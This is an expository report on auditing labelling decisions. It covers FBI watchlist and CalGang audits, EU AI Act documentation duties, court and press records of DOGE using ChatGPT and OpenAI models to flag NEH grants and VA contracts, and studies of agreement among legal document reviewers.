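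In this audit, the auditors started from investigations instead of listed names, so they could check recall against the FBI's own rule by looking for people who should have been on the list but weren't. In 32 of the 216 cases (15%), the FBI had failed to nominate at least one person, for a total of 35 people. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork. Others said they had lacked enough information, although the auditors thought the files suggested otherwise. The CalGang auditors had no comparable list of people the police should have entered.

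The auditors also tested whether the FBI removed people from the list after closing their cases. Of 85 closed cases, they found that the FBI had handled 17 properly, removed the person late in 61, and wrongly left the person on the list in 7. In two of those seven, the agent had written a justification for keeping the name, but both were preliminary investigations, for which FBI policy allowed no exceptions.

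The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found worse problems in older records. Of the 68,669 identities on a list of FBI-sourced records, 23,911 (35%) had no current terrorism case designation. At the three field offices, the auditors checked all such records, which covered 101 people. The FBI could not justify keeping 59 of these people on the list, where they had stayed for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of the 59 had died, and police and other officials had encountered ten of them a total of 49 times while those ten were wrongly listed.

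The auditors chose the 216 cases by judgement and did not design the sample to represent all terrorism investigations. The 15% figure therefore applies only to the cases they read, but it is enough to show that the FBI's controls had failed repeatedly in three offices.

The FBI removed the 59 names. In 2008 it had already given field offices a ten-day deadline to submit removals. When the Inspector General reviewed the subject again in 2014, he acknowledged that some areas had much improved, according to Courthouse News Service. Delays remained for suspects whom the FBI was not investigating. The Washington Times (2014) reported that adding them took an average of 44 business days, although the internal limit was five, and that removing cleared suspects took an average of 78 days.

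### What the files could not settle

A missing document does not prove that a label is false. The California State Auditor also reviewed nine groups that agencies had entered in CalGang as gangs, and found that the agencies could not show that eight of them had met the definition before being entered. In a follow-up, the auditors found that the groups from Sonoma and Santa Ana did meet the definition by the time of the audit. The agencies had broken the rule on evidence, but these labels may have been correct from the start.

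Sometimes the auditors could not reach a verdict, as when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed 11 nominations by legal attachés, the FBI's representatives in foreign countries. The current attaché did not know why a predecessor had nominated these people, and the auditors could not determine whether the names should stay. Without the reasons for them, these human decisions were as opaque as a model's.

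An FBI official estimated that the bureau had also nominated about 50,000 military detainees from Afghanistan and Iraq to the watchlist. The Defense Department had used its own criteria to decide who was a known or suspected terrorist, and FBI staff forwarded the names without reviewing each one. Many names came with little or no information about a link to terrorism. An auditor with access only to the FBI's records could confirm that the military had sent a name, but could not verify that the military had classified the person correctly.

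Even a complete file may not show that the person fits the description. The FBI could open a preliminary investigation on an allegation that a threat to national security might exist, and the investigation was enough to require a nomination to the list. A false accusation could therefore put someone on the list in compliance with policy. The auditors tested whether the list matched the investigations, which were a proxy for being a suspected terrorist. Similarly, in California, accepting an officer's description of a tattoo established only that the officer had written it, and the tattoo might not have been a gang tattoo.

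Auditors also cannot tell from the files whether the criteria are sensible. Agencies cited association with gang members in 44% of first entries in CalGang, and presence in a gang area in 30%. A teenager who lives near gang members and talks to them could meet both criteria. The California State Auditor mentions academic criticism that young people in such neighbourhoods find it hard to avoid meeting criteria this broad. Keeping more thorough records would not address that criticism. The auditors recommended public hearings on the rules, which would at least let people outside the police debate them.

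### What the EU AI Act requires in writing

Both audits relied on people's written reasons, or on a rule that people should record them. When a learned classifier applies the label, as a language model did for American humanities grants, the file on each person or item may contain no usable reason. An auditor can still examine documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires such documents for "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and many that police use to profile suspects. The provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, must prepare the technical documentation before putting the system on the market or into service.

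Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must explain the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the main classification choices, and what the system is designed to optimise. It must describe the origin of relevant training data and how it selected, cleaned and labelled them. It must also include signed and dated test reports and explain why its performance measures suit the system. Article 10 requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent", which is close to Jacobs and Wallach's question of construct validity.

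For the invented benefits office, documentation like this should show that the training labels came from old caseworker decisions. A reviewer could ask whether anyone had compared those decisions with the written rule on "close associates", and spot a bad proxy without running the model. The documents would probably not show that the model relied on postcodes unless the office had tested for this, because a provider can only write down what it knows.

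### Who checks the documents

In most cases the provider checks its own work, with no outside body involved, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation.

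Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and seven of them use the internal control procedure, including education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. If a European police force replaced a database like CalGang with a classifier that profiled suspects, the provider would normally carry out the assessment itself. This has the same weakness as CalGang's internal audits, although the Act specifies in much more detail what the provider must examine.

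Public authorities can still intervene later, but only if they decide to investigate. Regulators can demand the documentation and datasets. They can also obtain source code on a reasoned request if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask a regulator to organise tests if the documents do not show whether a violation has occurred.

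Biometrics, such as remote face recognition, is the exception among the eight areas. A provider of these systems may choose internal control only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises. Otherwise it must have the system assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks for those products, with added rules on access to data and models.

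Annex VII governs the outside assessment. The notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Its access to anything beyond the documents depends on conditions:

| What the notified body can do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Examine the training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Demand more evidence or further tests from the provider | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
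| Test the system itself | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| Access the trained model and its parameters | When this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has made a reasoned request |

Even then, access to the model remains subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. In Casper and colleagues' terms, assessors start with outside-the-box evidence, may move to black-box tests, and get white-box access only as a last resort.

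This order saves effort and protects trade secrets, but assessors need a reason to doubt the documents before they can examine the model. Suppose the benefits office's system had to go through this procedure, and its test files all came from the rural district where sharing a postcode meant sharing a house. The documentation would look complete and the accuracy figures good. An assessor who did not think to ask about cities would have no grounds for saying that the other means had failed, and so would never examine the model. Assessors can avoid this by requiring tests on different cases early, which Annex VII allows.

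### Dates and exclusions

These obligations do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until they do, an auditor in Europe cannot rely on the Act to ensure that an Annex IV file exists.

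Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could therefore cover a police gang database, but not a terrorist watchlist used only by an intelligence service. It also excludes a model that selects military targets, although armed forces have separate legal duties to verify what they attack. If a police force bought the same model for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use.

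## Court and press records of AI labels: humanities grants and veterans' contracts

In 2025, US officials used language models to help choose which humanities grants and which contracts for veterans' services to cancel. A lawsuit made public the prompt for the grants and some of the model's answers, and a leak did the same for the contracts. Outsiders can therefore compare each prompt with the rule that officials were supposed to apply.

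### The orders behind the grant cancellations

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, set out the evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

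The written criteria came from presidential executive orders. An order of 20 January 2025 required agencies to terminate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "environmental justice" grants and programmes "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and to identify grantees that had received money since January 2021 to provide or advance such programmes. Another order that day required agencies to end federal funding of "gender ideology" and defined the term. McMahon quotes two dictionary definitions of DEI but none from the orders. On 26 February, a further order gave agencies 30 days to review their grants and contracts and, where appropriate, cancel or change them to reduce spending or advance the administration's policies, so a grant could be at risk even if it had nothing to do with DEI.

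NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable, according to how closely it related to the subjects in the orders. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created within his executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Before they met the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these headings reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

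### The question Fox put to ChatGPT

Fox then pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT with a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published a list of the court exhibits that gives a slightly longer version, in which Fox also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Neither version defines DEI, and the government admitted that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

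The order targeted DEI grants and grantees paid to provide or advance DEI, but Fox asked ChatGPT more broadly about any connection to DEI. A project on the history of slavery might relate to DEI without running or promoting a diversity programme, so ChatGPT could answer Fox's question correctly and still mislabel the grant under the order. The prompt also required a "Yes" or "No", so ChatGPT could not express doubt or, as staff could, rate a weak connection "low".

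The AI also had little information to work with, because Fox gave it only the short description of each grant in the NEH's spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough.

The High Point Museum in North Carolina won a $349,000 grant to replace its ageing heating and air-conditioning system. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, the grant description said that new equipment would protect the museum's varied collections, help keep them accessible and use less energy. Given this description, ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that better preservation served "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". DOGE cancelled the grant after work had begun, and the museum recovered about 70% of the award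 through a termination clause.

ChatGPT assessed 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning and flagged only two. One was for a museum in Vermont, and its description mentioned climate change. The split looks inconsistent, but small differences in wording might explain it, so an auditor would have to read all 11 descriptions before calling it a contradiction. Other answers are harder to defend. For example, ChatGPT flagged a study of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes, and its explanation mentioned waste management and infrastructure but not diversity, equity or inclusion.

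### How DOGE used the answers

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into a list that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI and gave a "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he labelled a grant as DEI whenever staff had flagged it, so a "low" rating apparently had the same effect as a "high" one. A "Yes" from ChatGPT overrode a staff rating of "not applicable". ACLS says in its statement on the case that DOGE used the ChatGPT list instead of the staff list, but Cavanaugh testified that the final recommendations combined the two.

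Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had helped produce it. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose stated rationale made clear it had no DEI component. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples from the list, he disagreed with several, including a project to digitise African-American newspapers and another to digitise books with movable flaps. ChatGPT had flagged the second for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

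The government argued that ChatGPT had only helped Fox bring out the relevant context in the descriptions. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon looked for a case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant, but neither Fox nor the government could name one. Looking for overruled answers is a useful test of any claim that people reviewed a model's labels, because if a reviewer never disagrees, the record doesn't show whether they read the answers at all. Here, some rationales were so poor that a careful reader would surely have rejected a few.

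### Counting the flags and the cancellations

The share of grants ChatGPT flagged and the share DOGE cancelled come from different totals, though press accounts of the case can give the impression that they come from the same one. Rogelberg reported that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, or 91%, and that DOGE kept just 42. Those 42 came from a larger group of about 1,477 grants that DOGE put on its lists to cancel. DOGE spared about 40 of these, so it cancelled about 97%.

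| Group | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants labelled as DEI and cancelled | 1,057 |
| Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Grants spared | about 40 |

The table uses 1,162 rather than the press figure of 1,163 because ACLS gives 1,162 and the court record places the prompts in rows 2 to 1,163 of a spreadsheet. The press figure seems to include the heading row.

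The 91% figure is also uncertain. McMahon says DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and then cancelled them, but she cites the list of cancelled grants, not the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers. If her figure includes grants that Fox labelled because of their staff ratings, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for fewer than 91% of the descriptions. Counting the "Yes" answers in the spreadsheet would give the actual percentage.

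In either case, DOGE often cancelled grants that ChatGPT had labelled "No". If ChatGPT labelled at most 1,057 descriptions "Yes", it labelled at least 105 "No". Even if all the spared grants were among these, DOGE cancelled more than 60 grants that ChatGPT had not linked to DEI. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald's email of 1 April mentions a further aim, reducing the deficit. The 97% therefore results from several rules applied together and shows very little about how ChatGPT labelled grants.

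### Comparing the staff with the model

The exhibits include both the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers, but the way Fox used ChatGPT makes it difficult to measure how often the model agreed with people who knew the grants. McMahon writes that Fox used it for the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". Staff had flagged nothing in that group, so every "Yes" was a disagreement. If all 1,162 descriptions came from that group and ChatGPT answered "Yes" for 1,057, the model and staff agreed on only 105 grants, or 9%.

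Overlap and Cohen's kappa are uninformative here because both would be zero even if ChatGPT had flagged only a handful of DEI projects that the staff had missed. Overlap is zero because no grant appears on both lists of flagged cases, and kappa is zero because a reviewer who gives every item the same label agrees with anyone else exactly as often as chance predicts.

Fox may have given ChatGPT more than the "not applicable" grants. The spreadsheet includes projects on slavery and on boarding schools for Native American children, which staff searching for DEI might well have flagged. McMahon's account of the review doesn't break down ChatGPT's answers by staff rating, but an auditor could do so by matching the two spreadsheets grant by grant. Any grants that staff rated "high" but for which ChatGPT answered "No" would be especially useful, because they could show what the model missed. The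 auditor would need some care in using the staff ratings as reference labels, because staff rated how strongly a grant was connected to DEI and the other subjects in the orders, while ChatGPT answered whether it was connected to DEI at all.

### What the judge decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, because Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson and no statute gave DOGE any. The government argued, and McDonald testified, that McDonald had made the final decision. But he had written "it's your decision" in his email to Fox, and DOGE staff had written the cancellation letters and typed his signature.

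McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint. NEH grants pay for the grantees' own speech, not the government's, and she treated DEI as a viewpoint. She found that DOGE had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

Her remaining ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Fox's keyword list named racial and sexual minorities, and many of ChatGPT's rationales cited only the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about. Fox had endorsed such rationales under oath, saying that a grant for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

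None of these holdings depends on whether ChatGPT labelled the grants accurately. McMahon wrote that the issue was DOGE's attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not its classifications were coherent. A perfectly accurate DEI classifier would have raised the same legal problem, since it would have found the disfavoured viewpoint more reliably. She also counted the staff's own DEI ratings as part of the unconstitutional process.

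Her comments on accuracy are still useful to an auditor. She accepted that some flagged projects, such as an anthology of Soviet Jewish writing about the Holocaust, were logically related to themes the administration disfavoured. She wrote that "countless" others fitted no coherent definition of DEI. Her seven examples include an exhibition on whaling, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a plan to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. These are close to clear errors, but she chose them as illustrations and did not count the total number of such cases.

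People in the case also defined DEI differently. Asked how he decided what a minority was, Fox said it meant a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". McDonald associated DEI with advancing a particular social or political point of view, and he disagreed with Fox about the Colfax documentary, which counts as DEI under Fox's definition but not under McDonald's. Fox's definition also doesn't explain which grants survived. The list to keep included projects on German and British philosophers and an Italian composer, which a rule about any culture might have caught, but no projects on Indigenous Americans.

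### The government's defence

The government's best argument may have been that McMahon had no power to hear the case. It said that a dispute over a cancelled grant was a contract dispute, which belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the government. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had sided at least partly with the government in similar cases. McMahon replied that those orders did not cover constitutional claims, and that the Court of Federal Claims could not grant the remedy these grantees wanted. She did not decide their separate claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions.

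The government also argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon agreed that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But in the main precedents the government cited, Congress had written the limits on funding. In the NEH's case, Congress had instead told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities.

She rejected the suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, refusing to treat the model and the government as separate actors. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. This settles who is legally responsible for the labels, but it doesn't explain how the model produced them.

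Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that McMahon ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere. The ruling came from a trial court and could be appealed.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

The February 2025 order also covered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. The VA has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no background in health care or government, wrote a program that used OpenAI's models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them. He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and reported in June 2025 that the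 program had flagged more than 2,000. Lavingia had already published a version of the code with Elon Musk's approval.

The program prompted the model twice about each contract, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to label the contract "munchable" or not. Each prompt included only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model the VA was already paying for. The limit puzzled experts, because OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

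The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes labels that depended on how close a contract was to patient care. Level 0 covered direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, and was not munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work the VA could not do itself. The munchable levels included DEI programmes and services "multiple layers removed from veterans care".

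The prompt left important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" and DEI. It instructed the model to judge whether prices were reasonable but included no normal prices for comparison. One passage instructed the model to distinguish between two types of service but did not specify which to keep. The model also labelled many audit and compliance contracts as munchable "soft services", despite the prompt's instructions on such contracts. It flagged one of them even though its own output described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

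Reading a prompt can also show which mistakes its author tried to correct. ProPublica found that every clarification in the prompt based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one section probably dated from a session in which a colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. Such corrections tend to raise recall and lower precision.

### From contract text to label

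One of the flagged contracts paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, used to move patients who cannot move themselves. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" and required regular inspection. When the program prompted the model for the contract's details, the model returned "not found" for every field. It then labelled the contract "munchable". Its explanation cited a lack of evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support, and an assumption that the work was administrative.

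This error came more from missing evidence than from the definition of patient care, since the lifts are closely connected to patient care on almost any reading of the term. The program had extracted nothing useful from the document, and the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. ProPublica's account does not establish whether the relevant sentence came after the 10,000-character limit or the extraction failed for some other reason. An "unknown" label, with an instruction to send such contracts to a person, would have dealt with either problem.

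The labels on several contracts for internet service were wrong for a different reason. The prompt's rule counted services a hospital depends on as expendable. The model's stated reasons were that internet access was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. The first reason is a fair application of the prompt, since an internet connection does not treat patients. Better evidence would not have changed the label under this rule.

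The prompt also listed work that VA staff could "easily" take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies the government's use of AI, told ProPublica that outside firms could do many of these jobs more cheaply. Lavingia, who wrote the prompt, said that DOGE did not want to cancel contracts if the VA would then have to hire people, and that the VA was under a hiring freeze. The prompt therefore conflicted with his stated aim.

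The errors in contract values were much easier to find. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At those values, these contracts alone would have cost more than $37 billion. As with the infants in California's gang database, a search for implausible entries would have exposed the errors without anyone opening a contract file. Correct values were available in public databases. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

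### Whether people reviewed the contracts

Lavingia's main reply was that nobody was supposed to act on the labels alone. He told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and follow its output. The VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

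The numbers give this reply some support. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen contracts on Lavingia's list had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Even if all of the nearly 600 had been on the list, about 70% of the contracts he flagged would still have been in force at that point. So the label did not automatically lead to cancellation, whereas a "Yes" from ChatGPT apparently did at the NEH. The VA's review was still under way, however, and may not yet have reached some of the remaining contracts.

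Nobody outside the VA could judge how good the reviews were. Some employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. Without a record of what the reviewers read and why they agreed or disagreed, the confirmed cancellations don't show whether reviewers relied on the label or had their own reasons.

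### What the records settled and what they left open

In both cases, the prompt showed what the model was asked, and the code or testimony showed what text it received. An auditor can use these records to find an undefined term, a missing "unknown" option or a cut-off document without running the model. Official explanations were much less useful. One version of the letter to NEH grantees cited the President's agenda and a failure to comply with the grant's terms but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so an auditor who relied on it would have tested the wrong rule.

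The government first gave the grantees 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, none of which identified the selection criteria or mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to search again. The record may still have gaps, because ACLS says that NEH and DOGE staff also discussed the cuts on Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically.

None of these documents explains why a model gave a particular answer. Fox told ChatGPT to put "Yes" or "No" before its rationale. A language model writes its text in order, so the rationale cannot have helped to produce the answer, unless the model first worked through the question in text that Fox did not see. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That would require access to his earlier requests, which her account of the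 evidence does not establish. The words "at all" and the missing definition might be enough to explain many of the answers, and rerunning the prompt with different wording could test this.

The error rates are also unknown. ProPublica's reporters were looking for mistakes, and McMahon chose her examples to make a legal point, so the share of bad labels among these examples is a poor guide to the overall rates. Reviewers could still estimate the rate for the grants, because ACLS has published the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers. They could draw a random sample of both "Yes" and "No" answers and mark each grant as clearly DEI, clearly not DEI or borderline. They would first have to choose between the wording of the executive order and the broader question that Fox asked, and their choice could change the category of many of the grants on Black, Jewish and Native American history.

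## How far expert reviewers agree when they check the same items

Two careful reviewers who marked the same sample of humanities grants would probably report different error rates for ChatGPT. The difference would depend on how often qualified people agree, and much of the best evidence on that comes from lawsuits.

In many lawsuits, each side sends the other written requests for documents. A document that fits a request is "responsive", and the side that has it must generally hand it over. The requests serve as targeting criteria and are often vague. Large cases involve millions of documents, so law firms use learned classifiers to find the responsive ones, a practice called technology-assisted review. They then score the classifier against lawyers' labels.

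### 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation

In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two such classifiers, both sold by Relativity. The older tool learns from lawyers' labels as they work and moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. With the newer, generative tool, a lawyer describes the criteria in a prompt and a language model labels every document. Redgrave ran both on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records.

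The criterion required legal judgement. Keeling, the study's lead author, writes in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, that a document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal requirements. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what counts as reckless.

A team of 24 junior contract lawyers, the first-pass reviewers, eventually labelled every document. A subject expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 without seeing the generative tool's output, and found 73 responsive. Redgrave used the expert's labels as the reference. Against these labels, the generative tool had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the review that used the older tool had 64% recall and 39% precision.

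Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and compared the expert with the first-pass reviewers. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert had rejected 61% of those that they accepted. The overlap was 0.322. These counts for the sample are worked back from the percentages:

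| | Expert: responsive | Expert: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: responsive | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| Reviewers: not responsive | 25 | 851 | 876 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

The two sides agreed on 899 of the 1,000 documents (90%), with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.44. In most of these agreements, both sides rejected the document.

If Redgrave had scored the first-pass lawyers as though they were a classifier, their recall would have been 66% and their precision 39%, so a client who required 80% recall against Redgrave's judgments would have had to reject the human team.

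### What the 88% and the 64% compare

The two reviews used different rules for counting a document as found. With the older tool, a document counted only if the tool sent it to the first-pass reviewers and they accepted it. The generative tool's own label was final. Disagreement between the reviewers and the expert therefore affects the 64% but not the 88%.

By Cormack and Grossman's figures, the older workflow missed 26 of the expert's 73 documents. The tool had sent 71 of the 73 to the reviewers, who accepted 47, so lawyers had read and rejected 24 of the 26 missing documents.

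To compare like with like, Cormack and Grossman calculated the recall of both tools under both rules:

| Who has the last word | Older tool | Generative tool |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The tool | 97.2% | 88% |

The generative tool's lead disappears in both rows, but neither row shows that the older tool is better. In the first row, no tool could score above 66%, because the reviewers had rejected the rest of the documents the expert judged responsive. A gap of about five points is also small for a sample with only 73 responsive documents. In the second row, the 97.2% appears to count all 34,409 documents the older tool sent to the reviewers, or 76% of the collection. Only about 9% of those would be responsive by the expert's standard, compared with 29% of the documents the generative tool flagged. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the older tool this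 way would probably cost too much to be proportionate. They conclude that the two tools were comparable on this task.

Redgrave's comparison is still defensible as a test of two complete ways of working that a client might buy. Keeling reports that the generative review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time and the other review about 1,123. If the expert's reading is right, the client got more of the responsive documents for far less work, and may not care why. But the result does not show that the language model was better at recognising responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman raise the possibility that whoever wrote its prompt understood the criterion more as the expert did. Outsiders cannot check this because the prompts remain confidential.

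The generative tool's overlap with the expert depended on the cut-off. To reach 88% recall, Redgrave had to count documents the tool had labelled marginal, which gave an overlap of 0.275, lower than the first-pass lawyers' 0.322. Counting only documents labelled responsive or highly responsive raised the overlap to 0.421.

Both sides have a stake in this argument. Redgrave advises clients on document review, and Keeling wrote on the website of the company that sells the tool. Cormack and Grossman developed a rival method, S-CAL, and report that it roughly matched the generative tool after training on just 2,000 of the first-pass labels. But their point about the last word does not depend on S-CAL, and anyone can check most of the arithmetic from the published percentages. Like Redgrave's, their results come from one case, one review team and one attempt at writing a prompt.

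S-CAL's overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than that of the lawyers who had supplied its training labels. A model can do this because it fits one pattern to many labels, so the lawyers' random errors partly cancel out. But the model would learn any misreading that all the lawyers shared.

### Disagreement between experts and within one expert

The overlap of 0.322 is fairly typical. Cormack and Grossman collect these earlier results:

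| Who labelled the documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Retired analysts: a primary reviewer and each of two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| A merger investigation by the US Justice Department: the original review and each of two new teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One state archivist at two different times: three categories of record | 0.602, 0.642 and 0.806 |

Archivist Roger Christman had read 401,960 emails from the administration of Tim Kaine, a former governor of Virginia, to decide which ones the public could see. More than two years later, he reread 2,798 of them without seeing his first labels. Cormack and Grossman (2017) report in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that only 60% of the emails he classed as public records at least once received that label both times.

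Christman did both readings himself, so his inconsistency gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from slips and changes of mind. The much lower overlaps between different professionals suggest that they also read the criteria differently, but this is weak evidence because the documents and criteria differed too. An auditor could make a better comparison by having two reviewers read the same files and then having each reread some of them.

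Christman then reread, again blind, the 901 emails on which his two labels conflicted, and Cormack and Grossman treated this third label as final. The same approach works with several reviewers, but it requires a second reading of every document and a third wherever the first two conflict. In the opioid study, the expert and the first-pass lawyers disagreed on 10% of the sample. At that rate, the whole collection would need about 49,500 extra readings.

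A method that takes less work is to reread a document only when the reviewer and the classifier disagree about it. In Cormack and Grossman's simulations with the emails, Christman could have used a classifier to match the recall of his original review, with better precision, while reading far fewer messages. Cormack and Grossman also developed the classifier's method, but the final labels came from Christman's own blind readings.

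### How reviewers drift apart

A lawsuit in Ireland shows how trained people given the same instructions come to apply different rules. The administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had over 300 million documents to search. They hired experienced barristers at commercial rates to test the review process. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* describes how Harbison, Grossman and colleagues grouped the other side's requests into ten broad categories and briefed the barristers in pairs. Each barrister also read 10% of their partner's documents.

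Raw agreement between partners ranged from 56% to 97% across reviews. The category with the lowest agreement went through two separate reviews, and partners agreed on 89% of documents in the first and 56% in the second. A single test of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how clear a criterion is.

In one review, four barristers worked through similar batches at about the same speed. By the 35th batch, one was marking 3% of documents relevant, another 25%, a third 59% and the fourth 100%. Their documents differed but came from the same stage of the process, so the rates should have been close. Ten batches later, the fourth barrister was still marking more than 80% relevant, long after two of his colleagues had run out of relevant documents and stopped.

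Harbison and colleagues found that such reviewers had often formed their own idea of relevance from earlier documents, or had learned, usually wrongly, to associate certain words with relevance. They kept applying this idea even though their briefing notes gave the correct criterion. The classifier in the invented benefits office made a similar mistake when it learned to rely on postcodes. The two mistakes can reinforce each other, because tools of this kind learn from reviewers' labels as the review goes on.

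Some of these barristers had lost track of the criterion, but others had come to understand it differently, in a way that Harbison and colleagues would not call wrong. Reviewers often disagreed fundamentally, holding opposite views of the same document. A briefing at the start does not prevent such disagreements, but an auditor can at least detect them by giving reviewers some shared files throughout the work and tracking how often each reviewer says a file meets the criterion.

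### Why a ranking can survive disagreement

Some comparisons can still be useful when reviewers agree little. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees studied how having a different person supply the reference labels affects search systems' scores. Cormack and Grossman summarise this line of research as showing that assessors' labels differ but are essentially interchangeable for judging which system is better.

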